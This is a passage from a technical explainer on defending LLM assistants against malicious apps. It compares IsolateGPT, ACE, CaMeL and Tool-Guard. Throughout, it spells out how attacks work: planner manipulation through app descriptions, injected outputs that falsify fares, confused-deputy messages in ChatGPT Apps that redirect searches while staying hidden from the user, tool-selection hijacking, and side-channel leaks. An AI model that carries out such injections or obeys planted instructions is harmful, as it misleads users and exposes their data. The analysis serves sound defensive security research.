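The case for the two output attacks depends on Li and colleagues' account, unless the user lets the malicious message through. IsolateGPT's warning probably wouldn't help, because a reply from QuickRide fits a plan to compare fares, so the user would have to read the reply and notice the problem. An instruction to inflate a rival's fare would look odd, but a statement that ride-hailing apps are compromised could pass for a genuine alert. A user who had permanently approved the exchange wouldn't see either message. Li and colleagues don't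 mention a permission prompt when describing the attacks.

Neither group tested the slower attack through the hub's memory. The LlamaIndex code saves each response there, and the planner reads it at the next request. Malicious text in QuickRide's output could therefore influence a later plan even if the operators work exactly as Wu and colleagues describe. An attacker who controls only outputs could then undermine planning, which Li and colleagues say IsolateGPT protects.

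### The same weakness in ChatGPT

IsolateGPT is a research prototype, but a similar weakness exists in ChatGPT Apps, which OpenAI launched in October 2025 to let other companies' apps run inside a chat. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) studies this product, whose catalog grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 by early May 2026. All the apps in a chat share one context with the user, and a single model reads everything in that context and can call any connected app.

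The attack uses a function that OpenAI provides so that apps can post messages for the model to read. A language-learning app, for example, can use it after a quiz to ask the model for a review sentence. Wang and colleagues built a malicious app that finds tourist attractions and an honest one that searches for hotels. In their example, the user asks for viewpoints near Tokyo. The attractions app returns a genuine list, but also posts a message telling the model that the user is really going to Osaka and that any hotel search should use that city. The app also tells the model to reply with only a friendly closing line, so the user has little reason to notice the message. When the user later asks for hotels, the model calls the hotel app with Osaka as the location. The user may blame the hotel app or assume that ChatGPT made a mistake.

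Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, in which a program with little authority tricks a more powerful one into misusing its authority. The attractions app can't call the hotel app, but the model can. Wang and colleagues also tried a more direct version, in which the posted message contained an instruction to call the hotel app immediately, without a request from the user. The user would be more likely to notice this version, but it could do more harm if the app being called could send messages or confirm bookings.

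Both versions succeeded against all six ChatGPT models that Wang and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Thinking treated the posted message as if the user had written it, so the researchers reworded it as a correction from the user. They ran several fresh chats for each model and each version of the attack but don't report how often the attacks succeeded. They wrote both apps themselves and never submitted the malicious one to OpenAI's review. The hotel app had just one function, and the attack might be less reliable in a longer chat with many apps.

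The attack works with the documented function alone, but two undocumented settings made it stronger. One gave an app's message the same priority as the platform's own instructions, and the other hid the message from the user. Wang and colleagues found no outside developer using either setting in the app code they could analyze.

The researchers then checked ten possible routes into the context of GPT-5.5 Thinking. Instructions in an app's description influenced the model, which suggests that something like Planner Manipulation is possible in ChatGPT. The model also received instructions placed in the structured data that an app returns after a call, but it did not follow any version they tried. This test is the closest equivalent to the output attacks on IsolateGPT, so newer models may resist some of those attacks. The model did follow instructions that an app posted as a message, so its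 resistance seems to depend on how the text arrives.

Another successful attack used the user's own message. An app can place a quoted passage above the box where the user types, and the user sends it along with their next message. ChatGPT displays only the beginning of a long quotation but sends all of it, so an attacker can start with harmless text and put instructions after the visible part. Hub designs treat the user's request as trustworthy, and ACE makes its plan from that request alone. Neither ACE nor IsolateGPT has a feature like this, but adding one would let apps write part of the text that the planner trusts most.

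Wang and colleagues reported the posting function and its undocumented settings to OpenAI on March 9, 2026. OpenAI ruled the report out of scope for its bug bounty program, which treats prompt injection as a problem with the model's behavior rather than the platform. As of May 2026, the function and settings were still available to every connected app. Wang and colleagues argue that the ruling shows the program has no category for attacks in which one app manipulates another without stealing data.

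Removing the undocumented settings would be easy, since no documented feature depends on them. Wang and colleagues oppose removing the posting function because they say it would break a substantial fraction of apps. By their own count, only 75 of the 888 apps (8.4%) use it, so they may overstate the breakage. Their stronger objection is that app outputs and descriptions would still reach the shared context. They also doubt that app-store review can solve the problem, because an app can fetch the text of its messages from the developer's server after the review. IsolateGPT's assumption that reviewers have vetted the descriptions would have the same weakness if developers could change them after approval.

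### Can a model guard the boundary?

Wang and colleagues consider whether ChatGPT would be safe if each app had its own context. Their proposed design is much like a hub with spokes. A model summarizes the relevant part of the chat for each app, then inspects whatever the app returns before adding it to the main conversation. They conclude that this would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because the inspecting model is also open to attack.

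They compare this model to an operating system's kernel, which also passes messages between programs. The kernel checks who sent a message, where it is going, how large it is and whether the sender has permission. It doesn't interpret the contents, so nothing written in the message can change how the kernel behaves. A language model, however, has to read a hotel app's reply to judge whether it is safe. The reply then becomes part of the model's context and influences whatever the model produces next, including its judgment of the reply.

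Fixed rules can't easily replace the model, because a harmful reply may look just like a harmless one. A list of Osaka hotels might come with a note that the user prefers Osaka for future searches. The note could be an honest record of a preference or an attempt to redirect later requests. A program that rejected all such notes would also reject useful explanations.

To support their argument, Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Wolf and colleagues that if a model has any chance at all of behaving in a certain way, some prompt will bring that behavior out. They also cite a study by Kim and colleagues, in which no known defense could reliably stop a model from writing the word "purple", and a comparison by Liu and colleagues of ten defenses against prompt injection, none of which was reliable. This is good evidence against promising perfect protection, but a filter that stopped nearly all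 attacks would still be worth having. The research also doesn't show how hard it would be to fool a particular model in practice. The proof shows that a suitable prompt exists, not that an attacker can find it.

If Li and colleagues are right about IsolateGPT, the argument applies directly to its hub, whose model uses an app's output without inspecting it. On Wu and colleagues' account, the hub's operators are more like a kernel because they relay messages without interpreting them, so someone else has to judge what the messages mean. IsolateGPT leaves that to the user, and whatever the user approves goes to a model in a spoke, which is open to the same kind of attack.

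The argument is weaker when fixed code can check the reply, as when a fare must be a number. QuickRide could still lie about its own price, but it couldn't change MetroHail's. Wang and colleagues suggest a related approach for future work, in which developers declare in advance what their apps' results are for, so the system can reject any other use. Neither approach would work as well for emails or restaurant reviews, where the text itself is what the user wants.

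The damage also depends on what the model that reads the text can do. The execution manager that Li and colleagues describe reads the apps' replies, chooses the next app and writes the answer, so a single malicious reply can affect both the choice of app and the answer. If a model could only approve or reject messages, an attacker might trick it into approving a harmful one, but couldn't make it call an app or change a fare. The approved message would still go to another model, however, which might be able to do more.

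## Planning a task before reading anything an app supplies

In ACE, a model that Li and colleagues call the abstract planner reads the user's request and writes a complete program for the task without ever seeing an app's description, schema or output. A second component, the concrete planner, then looks for installed apps that can carry out the program. QuickRide's description, which led IsolateGPT to drop MetroHail from its plan, would reach ACE only at this stage, after the abstract planner has settled the steps.

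The abstract planner therefore has to write calls to apps without knowing which apps the user has.

### Inventing the apps a task needs

Li and colleagues borrowed their solution from programming languages, in which a developer can declare a component's inputs and outputs and leave someone else to write the code. A first call to the model turns the request into a list of placeholder apps, which they call abstract apps. Each has a name, a short description, and data types for its inputs and output, but no code. For a request to summarize a file, the model might list one app that loads documents and another that summarizes text.

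This works only if the placeholders resemble real apps. Li and colleagues observe that most apps fall into broad groups, such as handling files, processing text or retrieving data, and they steer the model toward those groups. They also prompt the model not to invent inputs that aren't in the request, or apps for work that plain Python can do, such as adding two numbers.

The 2026 version of ACE adds an optional context field that describes the abstract planner's environment and roughly what capabilities to expect. The field has to come from a fully trusted source and must not contain app descriptions or outputs. For example, a company could write that its assistant manages calendars and travel bookings. But if the company generated this text from the installed apps' descriptions, the planner would again receive QuickRide's instructions.

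### The language of the plan

In a second call, the model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, using the placeholders as if they were ordinary functions. Li and colleagues chose this language partly because current models write it well.

| Part of the language | Rule |
|---|---|
| Structure | One function, called `main()`, which takes no arguments |
| Branches | Ordinary if-statements |
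| Loops | For-loops over a range of whole numbers, and while-loops whose condition is a single variable. Neither may contain a break statement |
| Variables | Each needs a declared type, and every value assigned to it must have that type. A plan can replace a value but can't modify it in place |
| Data types | No lists, dictionaries or sets, because programs can modify these in place |
| Calls | Placeholder apps, a few planning functions, and basic operations such as arithmetic and type conversion. A call can't sit inside a larger expression |
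| Banned features | Opening files, running text as code, defining further functions or classes, and importing anything except the math library |

These rules make it easier for another program to inspect the plan before it runs and work out where each piece of data could end up. ACE's label checks depend on this analysis. ACE checks the types before the plan starts and again while it runs. It also replaces each call to a placeholder with a message to the orchestrator, the trusted process that starts the apps' containers, so the plan never communicates with an app directly. Li and colleagues concede that Python's behavior is too complex for them to prove their privacy guarantees formally, and suggest a purpose-built language as future work.

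Their simplest example is a request to load file.txt from the user's documents and summarize it. The two main lines of the plan are:

```
doc: str = DocumentLoader(filename="file.txt")
res: str = TextSummarizer(text=doc)
```

The first line calls a placeholder that loads documents, passes it the file name from the request, and stores the result as a string called `doc`. The second line passes that string to a placeholder that summarizes text. The plan then displays the summary and returns it.

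Suppose file.txt contained the passage from the email used to steal John's file. In ACE, the passage moves from one app to the other as a string. The plan has no line that searches a drive or sends an email, and nothing in the file can add one. The summarizing app may well use its own language model, so the passage could still spoil the summary.

Plans can also include conditions. Asked whether Bob and Alice live in the same city, ACE wrote a plan with three placeholders, which look up a user by name, that user's location, and the location's city. The plan stops with a message if it finds no Bob or no Alice. Otherwise, it compares the two cities and displays one of two fixed sentences, without any model reading the database's replies. But the abstract planner has to account for each case in advance. If the database contains several Bobs, this plan uses the first without warning.

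### Matching placeholders to installed apps

ACE's concrete planner replaces each placeholder with an installed app in two steps. First, it filters out irrelevant apps using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. It keeps the apps whose description embeddings are close enough to that of the placeholder's description.

Next, a language model compares the placeholder with each remaining app in turn. Its input is the name, description, inputs and output of both. It either reports that they are incompatible or accepts the match and writes two short pieces of code. One converts the inputs in the plan to the form the app expects, and the other converts the app's output to the form the plan expects.

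One published example shows why this code is necessary. A user asks for the details of a file in a Dropbox folder. The placeholder takes the file name and folder path as separate inputs, but the installed Dropbox app takes a single path. The model accepted the match and wrote code that correctly joined the folder and file name with a slash. Its code for the output failed, and the task ended with an error, because the app's schema was inaccurate. The schema placed the file's size at the top level of the app's reply, so the code looked for it there, but the app had put all the details one level down, under "metadata".

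The prompt for this step tells the model to match the apps if at all possible and to reject a pair only if the two descriptions have completely different purposes. The model may treat an input called "name" as equivalent to one called "id", and vague terms such as "keyword" as covering names, users or email addresses. This leniency helps because the placeholders are guesses and rarely have the same wording as a real app, but it also makes it easier for a malicious app to be matched.

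### Why one description can't remove a rival

Li and colleagues ran a version of the Planner Manipulation attack against ACE. QuickRide's description contained an instruction to use QuickRide instead of MetroHail whenever the user wanted a MetroHail fare. The user asked for fares from both services by name, so the abstract planner created one placeholder for each. The concrete planner matched them to the two apps, and the user got fares of 51.4 from MetroHail and 54.0 from QuickRide.

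The instruction in QuickRide's description failed because no model read it while deciding whether to use MetroHail. The model compared MetroHail with a placeholder without QuickRide's description in its context, and when it read that description, it was deciding only whether QuickRide fitted.

This test was easier because the request named both services. A user might instead ask to compare fares across all their ride-hailing apps. For such requests, the planning prompt in the 2025 version provides a function, GetAllImplementations, that returns every installed app matching a placeholder. The abstract planner could then invent a single placeholder fare calculator and have the plan query each app that matches. QuickRide couldn't remove MetroHail from this list, because MetroHail's inclusion depends only on its own comparison with the placeholder. But if the abstract planner writes an ordinary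 call instead of using the function, ACE picks one app and the user gets only one fare.

QuickRide can't remove MetroHail, but it may also be able to compete for MetroHail's place. The model that compares QuickRide with MetroHail's placeholder reads the instruction to use QuickRide instead, and might accept the match because of it. ACE would then have two candidates for that placeholder. This didn't happen in the published run, but the design doesn't rule it out.

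The separation gives stronger protection against a related attack. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied app descriptions that lead an assistant to misuse other apps, even when it never calls the app described. In one example, a user asks to transfer $5,000 between two accounts. The description of an unrelated backup tool tells the planner to email the account information to an outside address for verification before any transfer. The planner adds the email to its steps, and the backup tool never runs. The researchers altered the descriptions of about 40% of the tools in a public benchmark, choosing ones that tasks rarely used, and found that the attack often succeeded against each of five existing defenses. The attack has no obvious way to work against ACE, because the abstract planner reads no descriptions and the concrete planner can't add steps.

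Shi, Wang and colleagues propose Tool-Guard, a defense that also separates apps during planning, but only when a call looks wrong. The planner first sees every tool's description. Before each call, Tool-Guard checks whether the call fits the user's request and whether its inputs come from the request or from earlier results. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate list and plans the step again, querying the planner once for each list. The poisoned description can then no longer influence the tool it targeted, which remains available for legitimate use.

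In the researchers' own tests, Tool-Guard reduced successful attacks to a negligible level and used about 1.5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as no defense. It lets the planner adapt to results and use app descriptions to interpret the request, which ACE's abstract planner can't do. But Tool-Guard has to detect a suspicious call first, whereas ACE doesn't rely on detection.

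### Choosing among apps that match

Several apps may match the same placeholder, and each combination of apps gives a different concrete plan. The 2025 version of the paper ranks these plans by the privileges their apps need on the user's machine, such as network access (N), file access (F) and system access (S). The 2026 version refers readers to the longer paper for this part.

A plan's risk set R is the union of the privileges of all its apps. ACE prefers plan X to plan Y only if R(X) ⊊ R(Y), meaning that Y needs every privilege that X needs and at least one more. If neither risk set is a proper subset of the other, ACE breaks the tie at random.

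| Relation between the plans | Plan X needs | Plan Y needs | ACE's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y's set is a strict subset of X's | N, F, S | N, F | Y |
| The sets are equal | N, F, S | N, F, S | Random |
| Neither set contains the other | N | F | Random |

Li and colleagues give the first two cases, and the third follows from the rule. The rule doesn't count privileges, so a plan that needs only network access doesn't rank above one that needs both file and system access. This avoids deciding how much worse one privilege is than another, but it leaves many choices to chance.

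The rule also ignores how privileges are distributed among the apps in a plan. Li and colleagues give an example of two plans with the same set of privileges. Plan X includes an app with both network and file access, which could read a file and send it out over the network. In plan Y, one app has file access and another has network and system access. Y looks safer against theft by a single app, but ACE treats the plans as equal.

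### How a malicious app can still get chosen

Researchers have developed several ways to name or describe an app so that a model calls it instead of its rivals. In *ToolTweak* (2025), the attacker searches for the name and description that make a model most likely to call the app across many requests, when the model also reads the definitions of all the other apps. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) collects attacks on assistants that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It includes two simpler methods, one that gives the malicious app a name similar to a trusted app's and one that adds a promotional sentence to its description.

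Promotion should matter less in ACE, because the matching model never compares the app with a rival. A misleading name could help an attacker more. If the user asks for MetroHail, the placeholder's name will probably include "MetroHail", so an app called "Metro Hail Fares" would look like a good match.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, attacked assistants whose selection process resembles ACE's. An embedding filter shortlists apps, and a model picks one. Their attack, ToolHijacker, assumes the attacker can't see the other apps or query the assistant, so it builds a stand-in with its own filter, model, apps and invented requests. It then writes a two-part description for the malicious app. One part resembles the likely requests, which gets the app through the filter, and the other gets the model to choose it. With Llama-3.3-70B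 as the stand-in model and GPT-4o as the target, the attack succeeded 96.43% of the time on one of two benchmarks, where the malicious app always made the shortlist.

ACE's filter would probably not be much harder to pass. It compares app descriptions with the placeholder instead of the request, but the abstract planner aims for broad, ordinary functions, so an attacker could guess what a placeholder for fares looks like or run ACE's public code to find out. The persuasive part of the description would achieve less, because the model accepts or rejects each app separately and honest rivals remain candidates. Li and colleagues didn't report testing ToolHijacker, so it is unclear how well this would hold up.

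A stricter matching model might not help much, because a malicious app can have an ordinary description. A fare app described accurately as one should match a placeholder for fares, whatever its code does. The attack in *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) starts with a variant of an honest tool's description and repeatedly revises it using feedback from a stand-in assistant. It succeeded up to 92.13% of the time and remained effective against five detectors, and participants in a user study couldn't tell the resulting descriptions from honest ones.

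ACE's own tests include a similar case. For a question about investing in a new sector, the concrete planner matched a placeholder called MarketDataAnalysis to MarketAnalysisTool, which the benchmark had designated as an attacker's app. Li and colleagues don't count this as a security failure because the app suited the task. That is a reasonable way to score resistance to injected instructions, but a user could still be harmed if the app were truly malicious.

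### How the tie-break and the privilege rule could help an attacker

Li and colleagues didn't test attacks on the ranking of plans, so the following cases are inferences from the published rules. If the user asks for a fare without naming a service, and QuickRide and MetroHail both match the placeholder and need the same privileges, QuickRide should get about half of these requests. That is far less than ToolHijacker achieved, but a lot for a malicious app. An attacker with three such apps installed alongside MetroHail would get about three quarters, assuming each matching app is equally likely to be picked.

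The attacker could do better by declaring fewer privileges, because each app's developer assigns its privileges. If MetroHail declares network access and QuickRide declares nothing, QuickRide's plan needs a strict subset of the privileges MetroHail's plan needs, so it is always chosen. But the rule compares each plan's total privileges, so if another app in the plan already needs network access, the totals are equal and the choice is random again.

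However, an app that declares too few privileges limits what it can do. ACE's orchestrator gives each container only the privileges its app needs. If it takes these from the developer's declaration, a QuickRide that declared no network access couldn't contact its own server or send data there directly, though it could still return a made-up fare. The rule therefore favors apps that are less able to steal data, whether or not they are honest.

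Li and colleagues suggest ranking apps from trusted providers above those from unverified ones, which would help when the user has a well-known app installed. ACE could also let the user choose when several apps match, as IsolateGPT does. This would mean more prompts, but choosing between two named services is easier than answering most permission requests, and users probably care which company handles their trip.

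Any app ACE picks receives only the inputs that the plan passes to it. The app can't add a step or call another app, and its output must have the declared type. ACE's label checks can also keep sensitive data away from apps without clearance.

### Code written from an untrusted description

The matching model also writes the conversion code after reading the app's description, so a malicious description could influence that code. Whether this helps an attacker depends on where the code runs. In the published Dropbox example, ACE puts the conversion code and the app's function into one program, which suggests they run together in the app's container. If so, a malicious developer gains little, because the app's function, which they already control, can do the same things. If the code ran alongside the plan instead, it might be able to read or change data meant for other apps.

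The danger is greater when the attacker controls only the description of an honest app. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker who writes a description also controls the app's code, but Shi, Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who changes only the descriptions. A model uses a tool's description both to choose the tool and to fill in its inputs, and *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) describes an attack that aims to make the model replace an input with a value the attacker chose.

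ACE takes its input values from the plan, which gives some protection, but those values then pass through the conversion code. Someone who altered the description of a legitimate email app might get the model to write conversion code that replaces John Doe's address with their own. The result would still be a string in the right field, so it would pass a type check. Li and colleagues didn't test this attack, and a model might well refuse to write such code.

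Limiting the length of descriptions might help. In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, conventional injected descriptions succeeded up to 81.2% of the time on MCP Security Bench, but the best of them dropped to 31% when the length was limited. The paper then develops an attack meant to be harder to notice, so a limit alone is unlikely to be enough. It would be safer for the concrete planner to choose from a few fixed conversions, such as renaming an input or joining two strings, than to write arbitrary code. An attacker could not then insert a new address but might still swap two inputs, and some legitimate apps would no longer match.

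### When the planner guesses the wrong app

Because ACE plans without seeing the installed apps, it fails some tasks that an ordinary assistant could complete. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks, "Find my future flight." The abstract planner interpreted this as a search for flights and created a placeholder called FlightFinder, which took an origin, a destination and a date. The relevant installed app, ExpediaSearchReservations, looks up existing bookings. The matching model rejected it because its description didn't match the placeholder's. No other app was suitable, so ACE couldn't run the plan.

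An ordinary assistant would have had the Expedia app's description in its context and would probably have realized that the user meant a flight they had already booked. App descriptions let QuickRide mislead a planner, but they also help the planner understand vague requests. With GPT-4o, failed matches accounted for most of the tasks that ACE couldn't complete on one public benchmark.

The abstract planner's plan called FlightFinder with no inputs, which was a clue that the planner had guessed wrong. The prompt tells the model to invent only inputs that it can get from the request, and the user hadn't given an origin, a destination or a date. A simple check for missing inputs could have caught this before matching began, and the planner could have asked the user what they meant.

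Li and colleagues suggest that the user add more detail to the request, such as that the flight is already booked. This works if the user can tell what went wrong, but they would learn little from a message that no app matched. A context field describing the assistant as managing existing travel bookings might also have helped the planner, but someone would have to write that description and update it as the user installs new apps.

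Making the matching model more lenient would be a poor solution, because it had already rejected this pair despite a prompt that favors matches, and a looser rule would also admit more malicious apps. ACE could instead return to the abstract planner after a failed match and request a different placeholder. It should pass back only the fact that nothing matched, because the matching model's explanation could contain text from an app's description. An attacker would still have a little influence, since an installed malicious app that matches the first placeholder would stop the planner from trying a better one.

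## Checking data flows and running the plan

ACE checks the plan for data leaks after matching installed apps to the placeholders, when it knows which app will receive which data but no app has run yet. No app can influence the abstract planner, but the planner is a language model and could mistakenly write a plan that loads a bank statement and passes it to an app that shouldn't have access to it. Li and colleagues don't trust a model to keep private and public data apart, so ACE uses fixed rules for this check.

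The rules come from information flow control, a branch of computer security in which systems label each piece of data and track the label as the data moves. ACE follows a model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976.

### Labels and the order between them

In the simplest version, a label is a set of categories. A bank statement might have the label {financial}, and a payslip with a home address {financial, personal}. A weather forecast has the empty set, ∅, which means it is public. With three categories (financial, medical and personal), there are eight possible labels. Each app also has a label, its clearance, listing the categories it may see.

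Data may flow to an app if the app's clearance includes every category in the data's label (label ⊆ clearance). For example, data labeled {financial} may flow to an app with clearance {financial, personal}, but not to one with clearance {personal}. Some labels, such as {financial} and {personal}, have no order between them, so data may not flow from either to the other.

When a program combines data, the result gets every category from every source, an operation called a join. A message containing a bank balance and a home address has the label {financial} ∪ {personal} = {financial, personal}. The opposite operation, a meet, keeps only the shared categories. For example, a text sent to both an app cleared for {financial, personal} and one cleared for {medical, personal} can carry at most {personal}.

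Labels can be ordered levels, such as public, internal and secret, instead of sets. Denning's model only requires the labels to form a lattice, meaning that every pair has a join and a meet.

### The rule for calling an app

Suppose an app has clearance C and receives inputs with labels L₁ to Lₙ. ACE allows the call only if

L₁ ∪ … ∪ Lₙ ⊆ C

and then gives the app's output the label C, whatever the inputs were.

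The second part means that a forecast from an app with financial clearance counts as financial data, even if the app received only a city name. Li and colleagues chose this rule because an app may have access to anything its clearance covers and could put it in the answer. For instance, an app that takes no input might return a secret key. The drawback is that all results from an app with broad clearance are hard to use elsewhere, even a harmless "message sent".

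ACE is less strict about operations inside the plan, such as joining two strings, because no app sees the data. The variable that receives the result keeps its old categories and gains those of the inputs. A plan can therefore mix financial and medical data, and restrictions apply only when it passes the mixture to an app.

The user also labels the request, and every step counts it as an input because the planner wrote the whole plan from it. Suppose the user whose heart surgery was revealed to a travel app had asked for the doctor's appointment and the flight in one request and labeled it {medical}. ACE couldn't call a travel app that lacks medical clearance, even to pass it only a date and a destination, so he would have to make two requests.

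The three examples below, adapted from Li and colleagues, assume a public request, which adds nothing to the labels.

### Bank details in an email

The first plan loads the user's bank details and emails them. The bank app has clearance {financial} and the email app {personal}.

| Line of the plan | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `data = load_bank_details()` | ∅ ⊆ {financial}: passes | `data` has label {financial} |
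| `send_email(data)` | {financial} ⊆ {personal}: fails | ACE rejects the plan |

ACE runs this check on each proposed match between placeholders and apps. If the user has a second email app with clearance for both categories, ACE can use that one instead. If no combination of apps passes, ACE stops with an error message before anything loads the bank details.

### Leaks that take several lines

The app `network_send` has clearance ∅, so it may receive only public data. The next plan contains a loop that sends the variable `a` and then loads the bank details into it, which looks safe to someone reading the lines once in order.

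| Pass | Line of the plan | Check | Label of `a` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | `a = ""` | None needed | ∅ |
| First | `network_send(a)` | ∅ ⊆ ∅: passes | ∅ |
| First | `a = load_bank_details()` | ∅ ⊆ {financial}: passes | {financial} |
| Second | `network_send(a)` | {financial} ⊆ ∅: fails | ACE rejects the plan |

ACE finds this leak without running the loop. It goes through the lines repeatedly, carrying the labels over from one pass to the next, until the labels stop changing, and then checks every line against the final labels. ACE assumes that any loop may run any number of times, so it would reject this loop even if the loop ran only once and could never leak anything.

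The third leak goes through an if-statement. Here `SecretInfo` has clearance {financial}. The last line, added to the published example, shows where the check fails.

| Line of the plan | Check | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `a = SecretInfo()` | ∅ ⊆ {financial}: passes | `a`: {financial} |
| `b = ""` | None needed | `b`: ∅ |
| `if a[0] == "0"` | None needed | The condition: {financial} |
| `b += "0"`, or else `b += "1"` | None needed | `b`: {financial} |
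| `network_send(b)` | {financial} ⊆ ∅: fails | ACE rejects the plan |

Anyone who sees `b` learns whether the secret in `a` starts with a zero, even though no line copies `a` into `b`. A plan could copy the whole secret by repeating the test for each character. ACE prevents this by treating the condition as an input to every line inside the if-statement, so `b` is labeled financial in both branches.

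The published rules don't clearly cover a variable that is overwritten in only one branch. Suppose a variable holds bank details, and one branch replaces them with a forecast from an app with clearance ∅. The rule for app calls changes the variable's label to ∅. ACE lists the lines of the branches one after another for checking, so later lines would treat the variable as public, even though it still holds the bank details if the program skips that branch. It would be safer to join the variable's labels from running the branch and skipping it.

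Plans can also stop early from inside an if-statement, as the plan about Bob and Alice did when it found no user with the right name. For example, a plan might stop if the user's balance is under $1,000 and otherwise call a public app. The call would tell that app's developer that the balance is at least $1,000. The rules would miss this leak because they only add the condition to lines inside the if-statement, and the call comes after it.

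Li and colleagues' examples don't include either case, but the released code may handle both. Both would also be hard for an attacker to exploit, since the abstract planner would have to write such a plan by accident. Still, a formal proof would catch mistakes of this kind, and ACE lacks one.

### What the labels can't express

The check is only as reliable as the labels the user supplies. In the 2025 version of their paper, Li and colleagues mention research on inferring privacy settings from context, which would save the user work but make the labels depend on another component that can make mistakes.

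The labels are also coarse, because everything an app returns gets the same label. John's cloud drive holds both an annual report he wants to send and a file with his social security number. If he gives the drive the clearance {financial, personal}, he can email the report only through an app with clearance for both categories. If he marks the drive as public to make this easier, ACE will also let out the file with his social security number.

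The paper says that data can't move down the order without explicit authorization, but it describes no way for the user to grant that authorization or lower a label. Someone who wants to email bank details to an accountant has to raise the email app's clearance to include financial data. ACE would then also approve a plan that emails the same details to a stranger, because the app's clearance doesn't depend on the recipient.

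CaMeL, a defense that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, handles this more precisely. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL also runs a plan written in restricted Python from the user's request, but it tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks these tags against policies written as Python functions. A policy could allow a file to go only to the accountant.

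The source tag deals with a problem that ACE's labels don't cover. *CaMeLoT* notes that a fixed plan may not stop an attacker from changing the data passed to a correctly chosen tool. Suppose a plan looks up John Doe's email address in a contacts app and sends him a report. A malicious contacts app could return the attacker's address instead. ACE would allow this because personal data is going to an app with personal clearance, and its labels record how secret a value is, not whether it can be trusted.

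*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a study of information flow in assistants, gives some evidence that these checks matter. It reran CaMeL with its policy checks turned off. With one model, 138 of the 141 injections in one category got through, even though CaMeL still used its separate planner. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

ACE checks all the paths through a plan before it runs any of them, so a rejected plan has no effects. CaMeL checks calls as the plan makes them, so it may find a violation at the fourth step, after the first three have already sent an email or booked a room. However, ACE may reject a plan over a branch that would never have run, which CaMeL avoids by checking only the calls the plan actually makes.

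### Three kinds of process

If a plan passes, ACE's executor runs it. The executor consists of an orchestrator, a plan worker and one app worker for each app.

The plan worker runs the plan's code in a container that has no access to the user's files and can communicate only with the orchestrator. Li and colleagues use the container to guard against mistakes rather than malice, since the planner that writes the code is trusted but a model can still write bad code. Without the container, a faulty plan might overwrite an important system file or call an unintended service.

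The plan worker can't start an app either. When the plan reaches an app call, the worker sends the inputs to the orchestrator and waits. The orchestrator starts the app in a Docker container, which isolates it from other programs, and gives it only the privileges it needs. For example, an app that reads documents gets access to files, but a fare calculator doesn't. The orchestrator passes the app's answer back to the plan worker, which moves on to the next line. Apps have no direct connection to each other or to the plan worker.

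As it relays messages, the orchestrator checks that inputs match the app's schema and outputs have the declared type. It also tracks how much time and computing power each app uses. If an app exceeds a limit, such as a maximum running time, the orchestrator shuts it down and reports the failure to the plan worker. A malicious app can therefore waste some time but can't hang the assistant indefinitely.

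The orchestrator's main weakness is that it doesn't track which line the plan worker has reached, so, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, it can't check whether a call belongs at that point in the plan. An attacker who took over the plan worker could send the orchestrator well-formed calls that aren't in the plan. The label check wouldn't catch them because it ends before the run begins. But the orchestrator has a copy of the concrete plan, so a future version could reject any call that the plan doesn't allow next.

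An app in ACE can only return a value. Unlike a spoke in IsolateGPT, it can't request another app's help, so the user has no such requests to judge.

### Why the two output attacks fail

Li and colleagues tried both of their output attacks on ACE, using a request that named MetroHail and QuickRide and asked for their fares. In the first attack, QuickRide returned the warning that had ended the task in IsolateGPT. ACE's plan still called MetroHail, because that call didn't depend on QuickRide's output. The user got a fare of 51.4 from MetroHail and the word "TypeError" next to QuickRide's name.

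In the second attack, QuickRide returned an instruction to report a fare of $54 for itself and $85 for MetroHail. IsolateGPT had shown the user those figures, although MetroHail's real fare was $54. ACE again showed 51.4 for MetroHail and an error for QuickRide. ACE's final message was a template with two gaps, and the plan filled MetroHail's gap with MetroHail's answer.

The type check rejected QuickRide's answer because it was a sentence instead of a fare. But the attacks would have failed even if the plan had accepted any string, because no model reads the answers and decides what to do next. The plan would have copied QuickRide's sentence into QuickRide's gap without affecting the call to MetroHail.

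In the 2025 version of their paper, Li and colleagues wrote that under this second defense, a language model never has access to an app's output. In the 2026 version, they claim only that no model uses the output to control the plan. The later claim is more accurate, because ACE's own planning prompt describes each tool as a function wrapped in a language model. One app's output can easily reach the model inside another app, as when one app loads a document and another summarizes it.

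### What a malicious app can still do

QuickRide can still report a false price to win the user's business, because a false fare of 45.0 has the right type and label.

A malicious app can also write to the user wherever a plan accepts text, and most useful answers, such as summaries, reviews and search results, are text. QuickRide could return a message that MetroHail has closed down, or a link to a fake login page. ACE's template puts the message next to QuickRide's name, which should make some users suspicious. But if the plan declares the fare as a string, QuickRide could return "54.0" followed by a new line with a false MetroHail fare, and the user would see two fares for MetroHail.

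Similar defenses have the same weakness. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one of the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's tests was a set of hostile hotel reviews that the assistant quoted to the user word for word. Two other defenses, TACIT and FIDES, had trouble with the same case. The benchmark counted it as a successful attack because the answer contained text the benchmark was searching for. Whether this was a failure is debatable, since a user who asks for reviews may well want to see them as written, but the user could still follow an instruction in one of them. CaMeL is not designed to prevent such harms, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the problem will grow as assistants write more text that people act on.

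Li and colleagues leave side channels out of scope, but CaMeL's designers showed that they are a practical threat by demonstrating two working leaks against their own system. In one, the attacker deliberately triggered an error. A similar attack might work on ACE. An app with financial clearance could return an invalid answer whenever the user's balance is above some amount. If the error ended the plan, a second app by the same developer, later in the plan, would learn something about the balance from whether ACE called it. ACE carried on after QuickRide's error, but the error in the Dropbox example ended the task, so the attack would depend on the plan. Each run would reveal only a little information.

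### Containers and hardware protection

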